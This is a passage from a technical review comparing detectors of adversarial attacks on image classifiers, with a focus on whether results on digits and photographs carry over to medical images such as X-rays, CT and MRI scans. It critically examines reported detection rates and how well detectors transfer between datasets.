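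The clean tissue figures are doubtful. Naeem and colleagues derived a formula for the expected coverage of clean images, which for large sets is close to 1 − (N/(N + M))ᵏ. This gives 0.14 for the digits and 0.34 for the CT slices, matching the clean values in the Boundary experiment. For tissue it gives 0.23, less than half the reported 0.49. The reported coverage also conflicts with the reported density, which implies that the 5,359 images fall into about four spheres each. They can therefore reach at most about 22,000 of the 101,821 spheres, a coverage of 0.22.

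The tissue experiment must therefore differ in some way from its description. The false alarm on clean tissue in the example above is less reliable than the other results, because it depends on a density of 0.83 where theory predicts 1. The missed attacks are a more reliable finding, because densities of 3 to 8 are far from the threshold.

Research on image generators gives other reasons to be careful with density. *Data-Driven Modeling of Noise Time Series with Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) points out that Naeem and colleagues do not explain how to interpret values much larger than 1, and the attacked tissue images have values in that range. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) compared samples from two identical distributions and found that density was biased and variable with 10,000 points or fewer. However,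 *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found density unreliable as the number of samples grew. Neither result is about attacked images, but both suggest repeating the experiment with different sample sizes before trusting any threshold.

### The reviewers' objections

The paper includes Venkatesh and Steinbach's exchange with two workshop reviewers. One doubted that MNIST and FGSM could show the method's value and asked for tests on CIFAR-10 with PGD. The other also called the data too simple and wanted a test against the latest attack. Venkatesh and Steinbach replied that they had added two very different biomedical datasets, which they considered comparable to CIFAR-10, and that their two attacks represented opposite extremes of attacker knowledge. They also said they had wanted to avoid heavily used benchmarks because of overfitting.

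The reply is right that CIFAR-10 would not have answered a question about medical images. The claim that the medical sets are equally demanding is less convincing, because the images are only 28 by 28 pixels and a small network classified the CT slices almost as accurately as the digits. The objection to FGSM also remains valid. The smallest nonzero perturbation budget was 0.05, two and a half times what Finlayson and colleagues used on chest X-rays, and at 1.0 the attack can turn a black pixel white. The Boundary attack makes subtler changes, so its results are more relevant to a clinic.

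More importantly, Venkatesh and Steinbach report no detection rates, false alarm rates or AUC. They show that the typical density of attacked batches differs from that of clean ones, and conclude that a batch looks suspicious when 25% or more of its images are attacked. They do not report how often a clean batch of 100 images would cross a given threshold. They also tested no other detector, so their results cannot show whether a ranking of detectors on digits would hold on medical images. They recommend adding a formal statistical test, which would at least control the false alarms.

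### A statistical test on digits, malware and blood samples

Five years earlier, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues had applied such a test to three kinds of data in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017). Besides MNIST, they used descriptions of Android apps, some of them malware, and microRNA measurements from 3,966 blood serum samples, 1,280 of them from people with breast cancer. The microRNA data is medical, but each sample consists of five numbers rather than an image.

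Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of inputs within two sets with the similarity between the sets. In the usual squared form, it is

MMD² = average κ(x, x′) + average κ(y, y′) − 2 · average κ(x, y)

where x and x′ come from the clean set, y and y′ from the incoming set, and κ is a similarity score that is highest for identical inputs. If both sets come from the same source, the three terms cancel out, apart from chance variation. To find out how large that variation is, Grosse and colleagues resampled the data 10,000 times. The test raises an alarm when a value as large as the observed one would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

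This avoids the problem with the density rule, because the test computes a new threshold from each dataset. The 5% level can stay the same on digits and blood samples even though the raw MMD values differ. In the experiments, about 95% of clean sets passed, regardless of their size. But a fixed false alarm rate does not guarantee equal sensitivity. The table shows how many attacked inputs a set had to contain before the test raised an alarm in all 200 repetitions. The last two columns cover attacks on simpler classifiers, a support vector machine and a decision tree.

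| Data | FGSM | JSMA | Support vector machine | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50 | 100 | 10 | 500 not enough |
| Android apps | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| MicroRNA | 50 | 10 | No usable attack | 50 |

Detection was at least as easy on the medical data as on the digits in every comparison, probably because a microRNA input has only five values and an attack therefore changes a larger share of them. JSMA changed 16 of a digit's 784 pixels on average, but three of the five microRNA values. The decision-tree attack changed one pixel of a digit and one microRNA value. A medical image has far more values than a digit, so this advantage would not carry over to an X-ray.

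Grosse and colleagues also added an "adversarial" class to the classifier to flag individual inputs. On the microRNA data, the results depended heavily on the type of classifier. Under the strongest FGSM attack, logistic regression with the extra class misclassified 87.2% of inputs without flagging them, compared with only 0.7% for a small neural network. Testing only one of these classifiers could have led them to a wrong conclusion about transfer to medical data.

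The set test's MNIST results did not hold up against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that attacks of this type defeat their approach. Carlini and Wagner did not try the microRNA data, so the medical results still cover only the weaker attacks.

The test can also respond to changes unrelated to an attack. On MNIST, the MMD was 0.105 for clean digits and 0.281 for digits attacked with FGSM at a budget of 0.07. Mirroring the digits raised it to 0.306, and subsampling their pixels raised it to 2.159, far above the 0.603 for FGSM at a budget of 0.275. The test might also flag images after a hospital replaces a scanner or changes how it compresses images.

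### Work from 2026

Researchers are still improving batch tests, mostly on photographs. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that an MMD-based test caught 91% of attacked batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. They attribute the weakness to the fact that MMD mainly measures a shift in the images' average position. Their own test also compares the images' spread and how they respond to random noise. At a budget of 4/255, it caught nearly all attacked batches of just 10 images.

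Zhou and colleagues also expect that attacked images may be either more or less spread out than clean ones. This fits the reversal that Venkatesh and Steinbach found, and it is a reason to test for a difference in spread in either direction. Like the older tests, theirs can respond to harmless changes in the data. They report results on sets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so it is still unclear whether the improvement holds for medical images.

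Work on single-image detectors is also split between digits and medical images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and its two detectors caught every attack on digits at every attack budget. Babuc (2026), in *DAPHne*, tested a detector on images of cervical cells and bowel lesions but not on digits. Comparing the two papers cannot replace testing one method on both kinds of image, because their detectors, classifiers and attacks also differ.

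## Detectors tested only on clinical images

Most researchers who study attacks on medical images test their detectors only on those images, so their results can't directly show whether success on digits predicts success on medical images. But several teams used methods already tried on digits and photographs, such as kernel density and dropout uncertainty. Readers can compare their results with the earlier ones, allowing for differences in the classifiers and attacks.

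### Retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions

Ma and colleagues released their study as a preprint in 2019 and later published it in the journal *Pattern Recognition*. They believed it was the first study of how to detect attacks on medical images. They worked with retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin lesions, and sorted each kind of image into two classes, such as benign and malignant. Their classifiers were versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained on ImageNet, which they trained further on the medical images.

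The four attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD and the capped version of Carlini-Wagner, and none took the detector into account. They were run on images that the classifiers had got right. At a budget of 1/255, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner reduced the classifiers' accuracy on these images to below 1%. FGSM was almost as effective on retinal images and X-rays, but the classifier still got 30% of the skin images right.

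Ma and colleagues compared four detectors. One used kernel density and another used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). The other two learned to recognise attacks from the classifier's "deep features", the values in its second-last layer, either as they were or coarsely rounded. LID estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from an image:

LID(x) = −[ (1/n) · Σᵢ log(rᵢ / rₙ) ]⁻¹

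Here rᵢ is the distance from image x to its i-th nearest neighbour, and rₙ is the distance to the furthest neighbour considered. If n is 4, an image with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a LID of about 1.7. If the neighbours are at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the LID is about 8.5, because they are all about equally far away. The detector relies on attacked images having different LIDs from clean ones. It computes the LID at every layer of the classifier and combines the results using logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each layer.

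The table gives the lowest and highest AUC of each detector against the four attacks.

| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.000 | 0.993–1.000 | 1.000 |
| LID | 0.942–0.996 | 0.784–0.969 | 0.648–0.959 |
| Deep features | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987–0.998 |
| Rounded deep features | 0.989–1.000 | 0.876–0.992 | 0.865–0.955 |

Ma and colleagues concluded that attacks on medical images are much easier to detect than attacks on photographs, where they say detectors often have an AUC below 0.80 against FGSM or BIM. They did not test the detectors on photographs themselves, but took the figures from earlier papers that used other networks and attack settings. Their own LID results also fit the conclusion poorly. Against FGSM, the AUC was 0.784 on X-rays and 0.648 on skin lesions, both below 0.80.

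### Weaknesses in the tests

The skin test set contained only 107 images, of which the classifier probably got about 94 right. With so few images, the AUC of 0.648 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08. Even a detector that makes no mistakes on 94 attacked images could miss about 3% of attacks in the long run. The retinal and chest results are more reliable because those test sets contained 2,129 and 1,677 images.

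The AUC of 1.00 against unfamiliar attacks is also doubtful, because Ma and colleagues trained and tested those detectors on the same pictures. In the text they attribute this result to the detector with rounded features, but in the caption of their results table they attribute it to the one with unrounded features. Against FGSM on new skin images, these two detectors had AUCs of only 0.865 and 0.987, even though both had been trained on FGSM. Whichever detector scored 1.00 therefore did better on unfamiliar attacks than on a familiar one, most likely because it had already seen the pictures.

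The chest X-ray classifier was also weak. It classified 94.0% of clean images correctly, but its diagnostic AUC was only 0.61, so it was not much better than chance at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Both figures can be true only if one class is far more common than the other. Most successful attacks would then have moved an X-ray into the rare class, which the classifier seldom assigns to a clean image, so the attacked images would be easy to detect. But this cannot explain the equally good kernel density results on the retinal and skin images, where the classifiers had AUCs of 0.82 and 0.79.

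### Kernel density on photographs and X-rays

The kernel density detector worked on digits and on all three kinds of medical image, but failed on the photographs in CIFAR-10. A detector that fails on photographs may therefore still work on X-rays, and detection does not get steadily harder from digits to photographs to clinical images.

Some of this contrast comes from the attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack moved photographs only just across the boundary between classes, whereas the attacks on medical images had a fixed budget and could push an image well past it. The detectors also differed. Ma and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the density scores of clean and attacked images, so their detector could learn whether attacks raised or lowered the density, which a rule that flags only low densities cannot do.

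Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, made a fairer comparison by using BIM and ResNet-50 on both CIFAR-10 and a set of chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". The table gives each detector's AUC at the stated perturbation budget.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, 8/256 | CIFAR-10, 16/256 | Chest X-rays, 1/256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.764 | 0.875 | 1.000 |
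| LID | 0.808 | 0.903 | 1.000 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.914 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Support vector machine on features | 0.969 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Neural networks on features | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last two columns are the most comparable, because each uses a budget about twice what the attack needed to succeed on 95% of images. Kernel density still performed better on X-rays, but it did not fail against BIM on photographs. The surprising order of difficulty therefore holds within one laboratory, although the gap is much smaller than the older results suggest.

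Watson and Al Moubayed tested kernel density on another set of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR, in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*. One of their attacks was the version of Carlini-Wagner that limits the overall change to an image, which is closer to the attack that had defeated kernel density on photographs. The detector correctly classified 84% of images as clean or attacked under this attack, and 83% under PGD. These figures are accuracies, not AUCs, but they are hard to reconcile with the nearly perfect separation that Ma and colleagues found. Kernel density works on X-rays, though perhaps less well than the 2019 results suggest.

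Dropout uncertainty detected more attacks on photographs than on digits in 2017, but it was the least reliable detector that Yao and colleagues tried on medical images. Against PGD, its AUC was 0.619 on retinal photographs and 0.492 on chest X-rays, the latter no better than guessing. On the same X-rays, its AUC was 1.000 against a variant of BIM that carries momentum from one step to the next. A detector that does well against one attack may therefore fail against another, even when the images and the classifier stay the same.

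### Why attacked medical images stand out

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the high detection rates. The first is that the network represents medical images more simply than photographs. In the deeper layers, a photograph activates a large area of the network's internal map, while a medical image often activates only a small region. An attack that adds activity elsewhere is therefore easier to detect in a medical image.

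The second explanation is that attacks move the region that most influences the network's prediction away from the disease. Ma and colleagues located this region using a technique called Grad-CAM. When they attacked a photograph of a cat, the region moved from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In medical images, it moved from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. Both explanations rest on a few example images, and Ma and colleagues did not test whether images with larger shifts were easier to detect. Watson and Al Moubayed did find a similar shift with a different technique. In their example X-ray, the most important pixels were clustered in the chest before the attack and scattered across the image afterwards.

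Yao and colleagues give a mathematical reason why ordinary attacks produce unusual features. Consider a classifier with two classes, 0 and 1, and an attack that tries to change the answer from 0 to 1. Let zᵢ be one of the features in the second-last layer, and let wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁ be the fixed weights that connect it to the two classes. The attack reduces a loss J, which is lower when the classifier gives class 1 a higher probability p₁. The gradient of this loss is

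∂J/∂zᵢ = (1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

The first factor is always positive and the second never changes, so the gradient keeps the same sign throughout the attack. If wᵢ₀ is 0.2 and wᵢ₁ is 0.5, the gradient is −0.27 when p₁ is 0.1 and −0.03 when p₁ is 0.9. In both cases, raising the feature reduces the loss. BIM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, so their steps do not shrink as p₁ grows. An attack that continues after the label has changed can therefore keep pushing the features in the same direction until they lie far from those of any clean image.

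The proof concerns the direction in which the loss pushes each feature. The features may not move exactly in that direction, because the attack can change only pixels, and each pixel affects many features. Yao and colleagues therefore measured how the features actually moved and found similar directions across the steps of BIM and across different attacks. This fits the earlier finding by Feinman and colleagues that kernel density detected more attacked photographs when BIM ran for longer.

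With more than two classes, the direction is certain to stay fixed only for features whose weight is larger for the target class than for any other class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the chest X-ray set has two, so the number of classes might explain part of the difference in detection. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Yao and colleagues also got AUCs of 1.000 on brain CT scans with four classes, using five detectors other than the neural networks.

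The proof also applies to photographs, so it cannot explain why attacks on medical images are easier to detect. To investigate the difference, Yao and colleagues ran a stress test that changed each pixel by at most 1/256 to push the features as far up or down as possible. The features of retinal images and X-rays moved more than those of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. On this account, the same sensitivity makes medical classifiers easy to fool and ordinary attacks on them easy to detect.

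### Attacks prepared on another network

Most of these tests assume that the attacker has access to the hospital's classifier. An attacker without access would have to create the adversarial images using a substitute classifier, and the detectors perform differently on those images.

In *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images* (2020), Li and Zhu fitted a Gaussian distribution to the final features of clean X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and flagged images whose features were improbable under it. They set the threshold so that 95% of clean training images would pass, so they needed no attacked images to build the detector. The detector therefore relied on attacked X-rays having features that are rare among clean ones, whereas a detector trained on attacked examples can learn the direction in which attacks shift the features.

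The study tested each attack on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked X-rays. It calls its measure the F1 score, but it gives a system without a detector a score of 0.5, which fits plain accuracy on a set where half the images are attacked. The table also shows the share of attacks caught, calculated by assuming that the detector flagged 5% of the clean test images.

| Attack | Score, own network | Attacks caught | Score, substitute network | Attacks caught |
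|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.936 | 92% | 0.958 | 97% |
| BIM | 0.975 | 100% | 0.924 | 90% |
| PGD | 0.975 | 100% | 0.903 | 86% |

FGSM is the hardest attack to detect when the attacker has the real classifier and the easiest when the attacker uses a substitute. Li and Zhu explain that BIM and PGD refine the perturbation for a particular network, so they distort the substitute's features more than the real classifier's. The perturbation budget also differed, at 0.02 for attacks on the real classifier and 0.05 for attacks on the substitute. But a larger budget should make detection easier, so it cannot explain why the detector missed more BIM and PGD attacks when the attacker used a substitute.

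Kernel density can do no better than chance at detecting attacks on chest X-rays. Yao and colleagues prepared ordinary BIM attacks on a substitute network with the same design as the target, at a budget of 4/256. When both networks were VGG-16, the attack succeeded on 98.3% of chest X-rays, and kernel density had an AUC of 0.464, compared with 0.892 for the Mahalanobis detector. With ResNet-50, kernel density scored 0.926. The choice of classifier can therefore matter as much as the difference between photographs and X-rays, and a single nearly perfect AUC on clinical images is weak evidence that a detector suits them in general.

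### Smaller perturbations in cancer scans

Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, used three types of cancer image: CT scans of lung nodules, mammograms and brain MRI scans. They trained five detectors on clean images and images altered by BIM attacks. Two detectors were neural networks that took the image itself as input, and three were simpler classifiers that used features from a neural network. The table shows the percentage of images each detector classified correctly when half were clean and half were altered by a PGD attack with a budget of 0.004 (about 1/255).

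| Detector | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| DenseNet | 99.7 | 99.9 | 80.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.1 | 75.6 | 93.9 |
| Support vector machine | 92.6 | 74.4 | 83.9 |
| Random forest | 90.6 | 67.1 | 86.9 |

The ranking changes even between types of clinical image. DenseNet ranked second on CT and mammography but last on MRI. Under FGSM at the same budget, the random forest was the best detector on MRI, with 96.5%, and the worst on mammograms, with 58.8%. If CT results are not a reliable basis for choosing a detector for MRI, there is little reason to think that digit results would be.

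All five detectors generally did better as the perturbation budget grew, and they missed more attacks when it fell below 0.004. Training on smaller perturbations helped, but if the perturbations were too small, the detectors could not learn to tell clean images from attacked ones. This dependence on the budget is an important limit on the other clinical studies, many of which tested detectors at one fixed budget. Ma and colleagues do not state a budget for their detection tests.

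Joel and colleagues argue that the attacks their detectors miss are also less likely to change a diagnosis. That may be true of their own classifiers, but it is not true of every medical classifier. On Ma and colleagues' chest X-rays, a PGD attack with a budget of only 0.3/255 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.56%. A change that small is less than one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit file, so only file formats with more levels could store it.

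Detection also has to improve the final diagnosis. On a mixture of clean images and BIM attacks, the CT classifier's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 75.6% after the ResNet detector removed the images it flagged. Its accuracy on clean images alone was 75.4%. Accuracy on mammograms also recovered fully, but accuracy on MRI reached 74.1%, compared with 92.4% on clean images. Joel and colleagues counted wrongly removed clean images against the system, which makes this measure more realistic than the detector's accuracy alone.

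### Unfamiliar attacks and the explanation-based detector

A hospital cannot know in advance which attack it will face. For this situation, Watson and Al Moubayed designed a detector that uses SHAP values, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. They trained a variational autoencoder, a variant of the network MagNet uses, on the SHAP values of clean chest X-rays only. The autoencoder should reconstruct the SHAP values of attacked images less accurately, and a second classifier learns how large the error must be to count as suspicious.

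This detector classified 88% of images correctly under PGD and 85% under Carlini-Wagner. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 88% and 86%, when the second classifier was trained on one attack and tested on the other. A convolutional network trained directly on the SHAP values of attacked images classified every image correctly under the attack used in training, but only 55% to 65% under the other attack. The accuracy of kernel density also fell, from 83–84% to 66–72%.

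These results contradict the perfect transfer between attacks that Ma and colleagues reported. They also suggest that a perfect score from any detector trained on attacked images, whether digits or X-rays, may mean only that the detector has learned to recognise one attack.

The autoencoder-based detectors made disproportionately many errors on X-rays showing an enlarged heart, the condition the classifier had to recognise. The condition was present in 29% of all the X-rays but in 40% of those the detectors got wrong. Watson and Al Moubayed found that the detectors were more likely to flag X-rays with the condition as attacked. In a clinic, such false alarms would be more likely to delay patients who need attention, which an overall accuracy of 88% does not show.

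### Mahalanobis distance on blood cells

The Mahalanobis detector comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). It compares an image's features with the average features of each class:

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the list of features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is closer to zero for typical images. Suppose two independent features each differ from the class average by 0.5. A feature with a standard deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while one with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 25, because a difference of 0.5 is very unusual for that feature. Before scoring, the method shifts the image slightly towards its nearest class. It then combines the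 scores from all layers, using weights learned by logistic regression.

*Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Uwimana and Senanayake, 2021) tested this detector on 27,558 images of blood cells, half of them infected with malaria parasites. The AUC was at least 0.99 against FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner, but only 0.836 against DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class. LID had a lower AUC against every attack, including 0.780 against DeepFool. The paper reports identical AUCs for two networks whose other measures differ, so at least one set of AUCs is probably a copying error.

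The DeepFool result suggests that attacks that stop just past the decision boundary are harder to detect on clinical images too. If so, detection on medical images seems easy partly because detectors are tested mainly on attacks that go further past it than necessary.

The ranking of these two detectors is unusually consistent when attacks target only the classifier. The Mahalanobis detector matched or beat LID in every such comparison by Uwimana and Senanayake, and Yao and colleagues found the same on retinal images, X-rays, brain scans and CIFAR-10. It also beat LID in Rojas's 2025 results on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and photographed house numbers. On MNIST, Rojas found that both detectors were perfect at the attack budget that reliably fooled the classifier. For these attacks, results on photographs therefore correctly predicted the ranking on medical images, but results on MNIST could not because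 the detectors tied.

### Hardened classifiers and work from 2026

The classifier's training also affects detection. In *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, Li, Pan and Zhu (2020) combined a detector with adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the classifier's training set. Their images were optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. They modelled only the features of clean images, as in the earlier chest X-ray study, but used a mixture of Gaussian distributions for each class.

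Against PGD with a budget of 0.005, the detector's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.852 with an ordinary classifier and 0.973 with a hardened one. These scores are not directly comparable, because the measure depends on the mix of clean and attacked images, which differed between the two tests. Li and colleagues used 1,000 clean images in each test but counted only successful attacks, of which there were 885 on the ordinary classifier and 136 on the hardened one. The drop in successful attacks is clearer evidence that hardening helped.

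In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), a strong set of attacks with a budget of 4/255 reduced the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of ordinarily trained classifiers to 0% on five MedMNIST datasets. Adversarially trained classifiers kept between 57% and 74%. The vulnerability that Ma and colleagues described therefore depends heavily on how a classifier is trained, not only on the images. If the sensitivity of a classifier's features also explains why attacks are easy to detect, the nearly perfect detection AUCs for ordinary classifiers may not hold for adversarially trained ones.

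*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a detector for radiological images that needs no training. It alters each image and measures how much the classifier's prediction changes, a method closely related to feature squeezing. The paper reports unusually high detection rates when the attacker has full access to the classifier, and claims that nobody could craft an attack that adapts to the detector. Earlier results give reason to doubt that claim until independent researchers have tried to craft one. In the 2023 experiments by Yao and colleagues, an attack designed to evade detectors in general, without knowledge of the one in use, lowered most of the nearly perfect AUCs on medical images to below 0.80. Under that attack, the Mahalanobis detector usually scored lower than LID.

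## Trained detectors moved unchanged to another dataset

In the experiments described so far, researchers fitted each detector to the kind of image it would later check. In weight transfer, a detector trained on one dataset is used unchanged to detect attacks on another. This is the strictest test of transfer because the detector cannot adjust to differences between the datasets. If weight transfer worked, a hospital could use an existing detector without collecting training images or creating attacks of its own.

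Some researchers set a new threshold using clean images from the new dataset, while others keep the old one. The old threshold can cause many errors even when the detector's scores still separate attacked images from clean ones, so a poor result with it does not prove that the detector's weights failed on the new dataset.

### Detectors that depend on one classifier

Kernel density, LID and the Mahalanobis distance all use values from inside the classifier. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to the classifier. These detectors cannot move unchanged from digits to X-rays, because the X-ray classifier is a different network.

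If the digit classifier has 64 features in its last hidden layer and the X-ray classifier has 2,048, a detector built for the first cannot take input from the second. Keeping only the first 64 X-ray features would not help, because feature 17 might respond to closed loops in the digit classifier and to rib edges in the X-ray classifier. Even two networks trained separately on the same images usually arrange their features differently.

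Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, measured how much changing the classifier harms a detector. They trained a detector on the features of one classifier, then replaced that classifier with another trained on the same dataset. The classifiers were ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2. The datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, with the STL-10 photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

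Their detector turns the features from four depths of the classifier into four lists of 128 numbers, and a graph network judges how these lists relate to each other. After the classifier changes, GraphRectify leaves the graph network as it was and trains only an interface that translates the new features. Part of this interface corrects each list:

ṽ = v + 0.1 · tanh(R(v, u))

Here v is the list from the new classifier, u is the list from the old classifier for the same image, and R is a small trained network. The function tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1, so the correction cannot change any number by more than 0.1.

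The table compares the AUC of this method, the old detector reused directly, and a newly trained detector. The figures are averages over three changes of network, four attacks and five amounts of training data.

| Dataset | Reused directly | Newly trained | Adapted with GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.336 | 0.897 | 0.915 |
| STL-10 | 0.400 | 0.803 | 0.776 |
| SVHN | 0.161 | 0.819 | 0.938 |
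| All three | 0.299 | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The reused detectors did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.299. Incompatible features alone would more likely give an AUC of around 0.5, but all the attacks in this study were detector-aware, meaning they were also designed to lower the detector's score. The result is therefore not comparable with those from detector-unaware tests. Also, where the layers of the two networks differed in size, an interface with random weights connected the new classifier to the old detector. For these reasons, Vashagh and Razavi-Far base their main claims on the comparison with newly trained detectors.

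That comparison favours adaptation only when there is enough data. With 1% of the training data, which is 420 images for CIFAR-10, a newly trained detector had an average AUC of 0.789 and an adapted one 0.764. The new detectors also trained only briefly on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, for at most 100 batches of 128 images, and longer training might have closed the gap on CIFAR-10. But adaptation had its largest advantage on SVHN, where both kinds of detector could train for six times as long.

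GraphRectify handles a change of network, not of dataset. Both classifiers must perform the same task, and the method runs the old classifier on every new image to obtain u. To move a digit detector to X-rays this way, a hospital would have to run a digit classifier on every X-ray, and there is little reason to expect that classifier's features to provide useful guidance.

### Detectors that look only at the image

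A detector that works directly on the image avoids the problem of incompatible features. Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022), in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, built one from three convolutional layers and trained it separately from the classifier. Its score is the average size of the last layer's outputs, which they call the energy:

E = (1/n) · Σᵢ |zᵢ|

Here z₁ to zₙ are the outputs. For outputs of 2, −1, 0 and 3, the energy would be 1.5. Because the energy is an average, the detector can process images of different sizes. Training pushes the energy of clean images towards 0.1 and that of attacked images towards 2, and the detector flags images with a high energy. The attacked training images were generated using PGD with a budget of 8/255.

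Moitra and colleagues took a detector trained on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs used at 64 by 64 pixels, and tested it on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They also tested a detector trained on CIFAR-100 on TinyImageNet and CIFAR-10. They kept the weights frozen but reset the threshold so that 5% of clean images from the new dataset would exceed it. The table gives the AUCs they report, including those for a detector trained and tested on CIFAR-100 for comparison. AutoAttack adjusts its settings to each target, and Square changes randomly chosen squares of the image.

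| Attack | Stayed on CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet to CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet to CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 to TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| AutoAttack | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Square | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Random noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Moving the detectors did not reduce their performance against PGD at the budget used in training. At half that budget, the moved detectors were hardly better than guessing, although the one that stayed on CIFAR-100 still worked well. An experimenter who tested only one of these budgets could have concluded either that the weights transfer perfectly or that they do not transfer at all. The smaller budgets matter more for medical images, since attacks on Ma and colleagues' classifiers succeeded at 1/255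 or less.

On CIFAR-100, the detector trained on TinyImageNet detected AutoAttack, Carlini-Wagner and Square attacks as well as the one trained on CIFAR-100. Results for these attacks were worst when the detector was trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on TinyImageNet. This may mean that CIFAR-100's smaller photographs are worse training data, or that these attacks are harder to detect on TinyImageNet.

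The figures are probably not true AUCs. An AUC does not depend on the threshold, but when Moitra and colleagues raised the threshold from the 90th to the 97th percentile of clean energies in a test on CIFAR-100, the reported value for PGD at 4/255 fell from 0.95 to 0.80. The figures look more like the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images that pass. With 5% false alarms, a detector that caught every attack would score 0.975 on this measure, close to the 0.98 that appears often in the table.

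If this reading is right, a score of 0.55 means the detector caught only about 15% of attacked images at a false alarm rate of 5%. The true AUC would be somewhat higher, because many attacked images could have raised energy without reaching the threshold. Part of the failure might then come from the threshold, but a detector that misses about 85% of attacks is still of little use.

The detector flagged random noise as reliably as PGD attacks, although random noise is not designed to fool a classifier. It seems to recognise added noise in general. Such noise looks similar on many kinds of photograph, which helps to explain why the weights transfer as well as they do. In a hospital, this could cause false alarms because some genuine scans are noisy.

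### False alarms after training on uniform images

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how much the variety of training images matters. Their detector describes an image as a combination of fixed mathematical patterns, some coarse and some fine, centred on different parts of the image. It adds up the contributions of patterns of similar fineness and passes the totals to a support vector machine, the only trained part. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the detector was 99.99% accurate on MNIST, 96.6% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet in one set of tests.

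The description has a property that should help the detector transfer. If F is the calculation that measures how strongly each pattern is present, then

F(x + δ) = F(x) + F(δ)

where x is the clean image and δ is the perturbation. A given perturbation therefore adds the same amount to the measurements of a face, a truck or an X-ray. However, the part that comes from the clean image, F(x), still changes with the dataset.

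The study moved trained detectors between ImageNet and three sets of face photographs: MEDS (which is not a medical dataset), Multi-PIE and PubFig. The attack was a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a classifier on many images. The false alarm rates in the table are calculated from the reported accuracy and detection rates, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Trained on | Tested on | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged |
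|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | MEDS | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Multi-PIE | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | PubFig | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Multi-PIE | MEDS | 100.0% | 9% |
| MEDS | ImageNet | 95.0% | 35% |
| PubFig | ImageNet | 98.9% | 45% |
| Multi-PIE | ImageNet | 99.9% | 82% |

A detector trained on ImageNet's varied photographs worked almost perfectly on faces. Detectors trained on faces still caught attacks on ImageNet but also flagged 35% to 82% of clean photographs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in the face images and recommend training on sufficiently diverse data.

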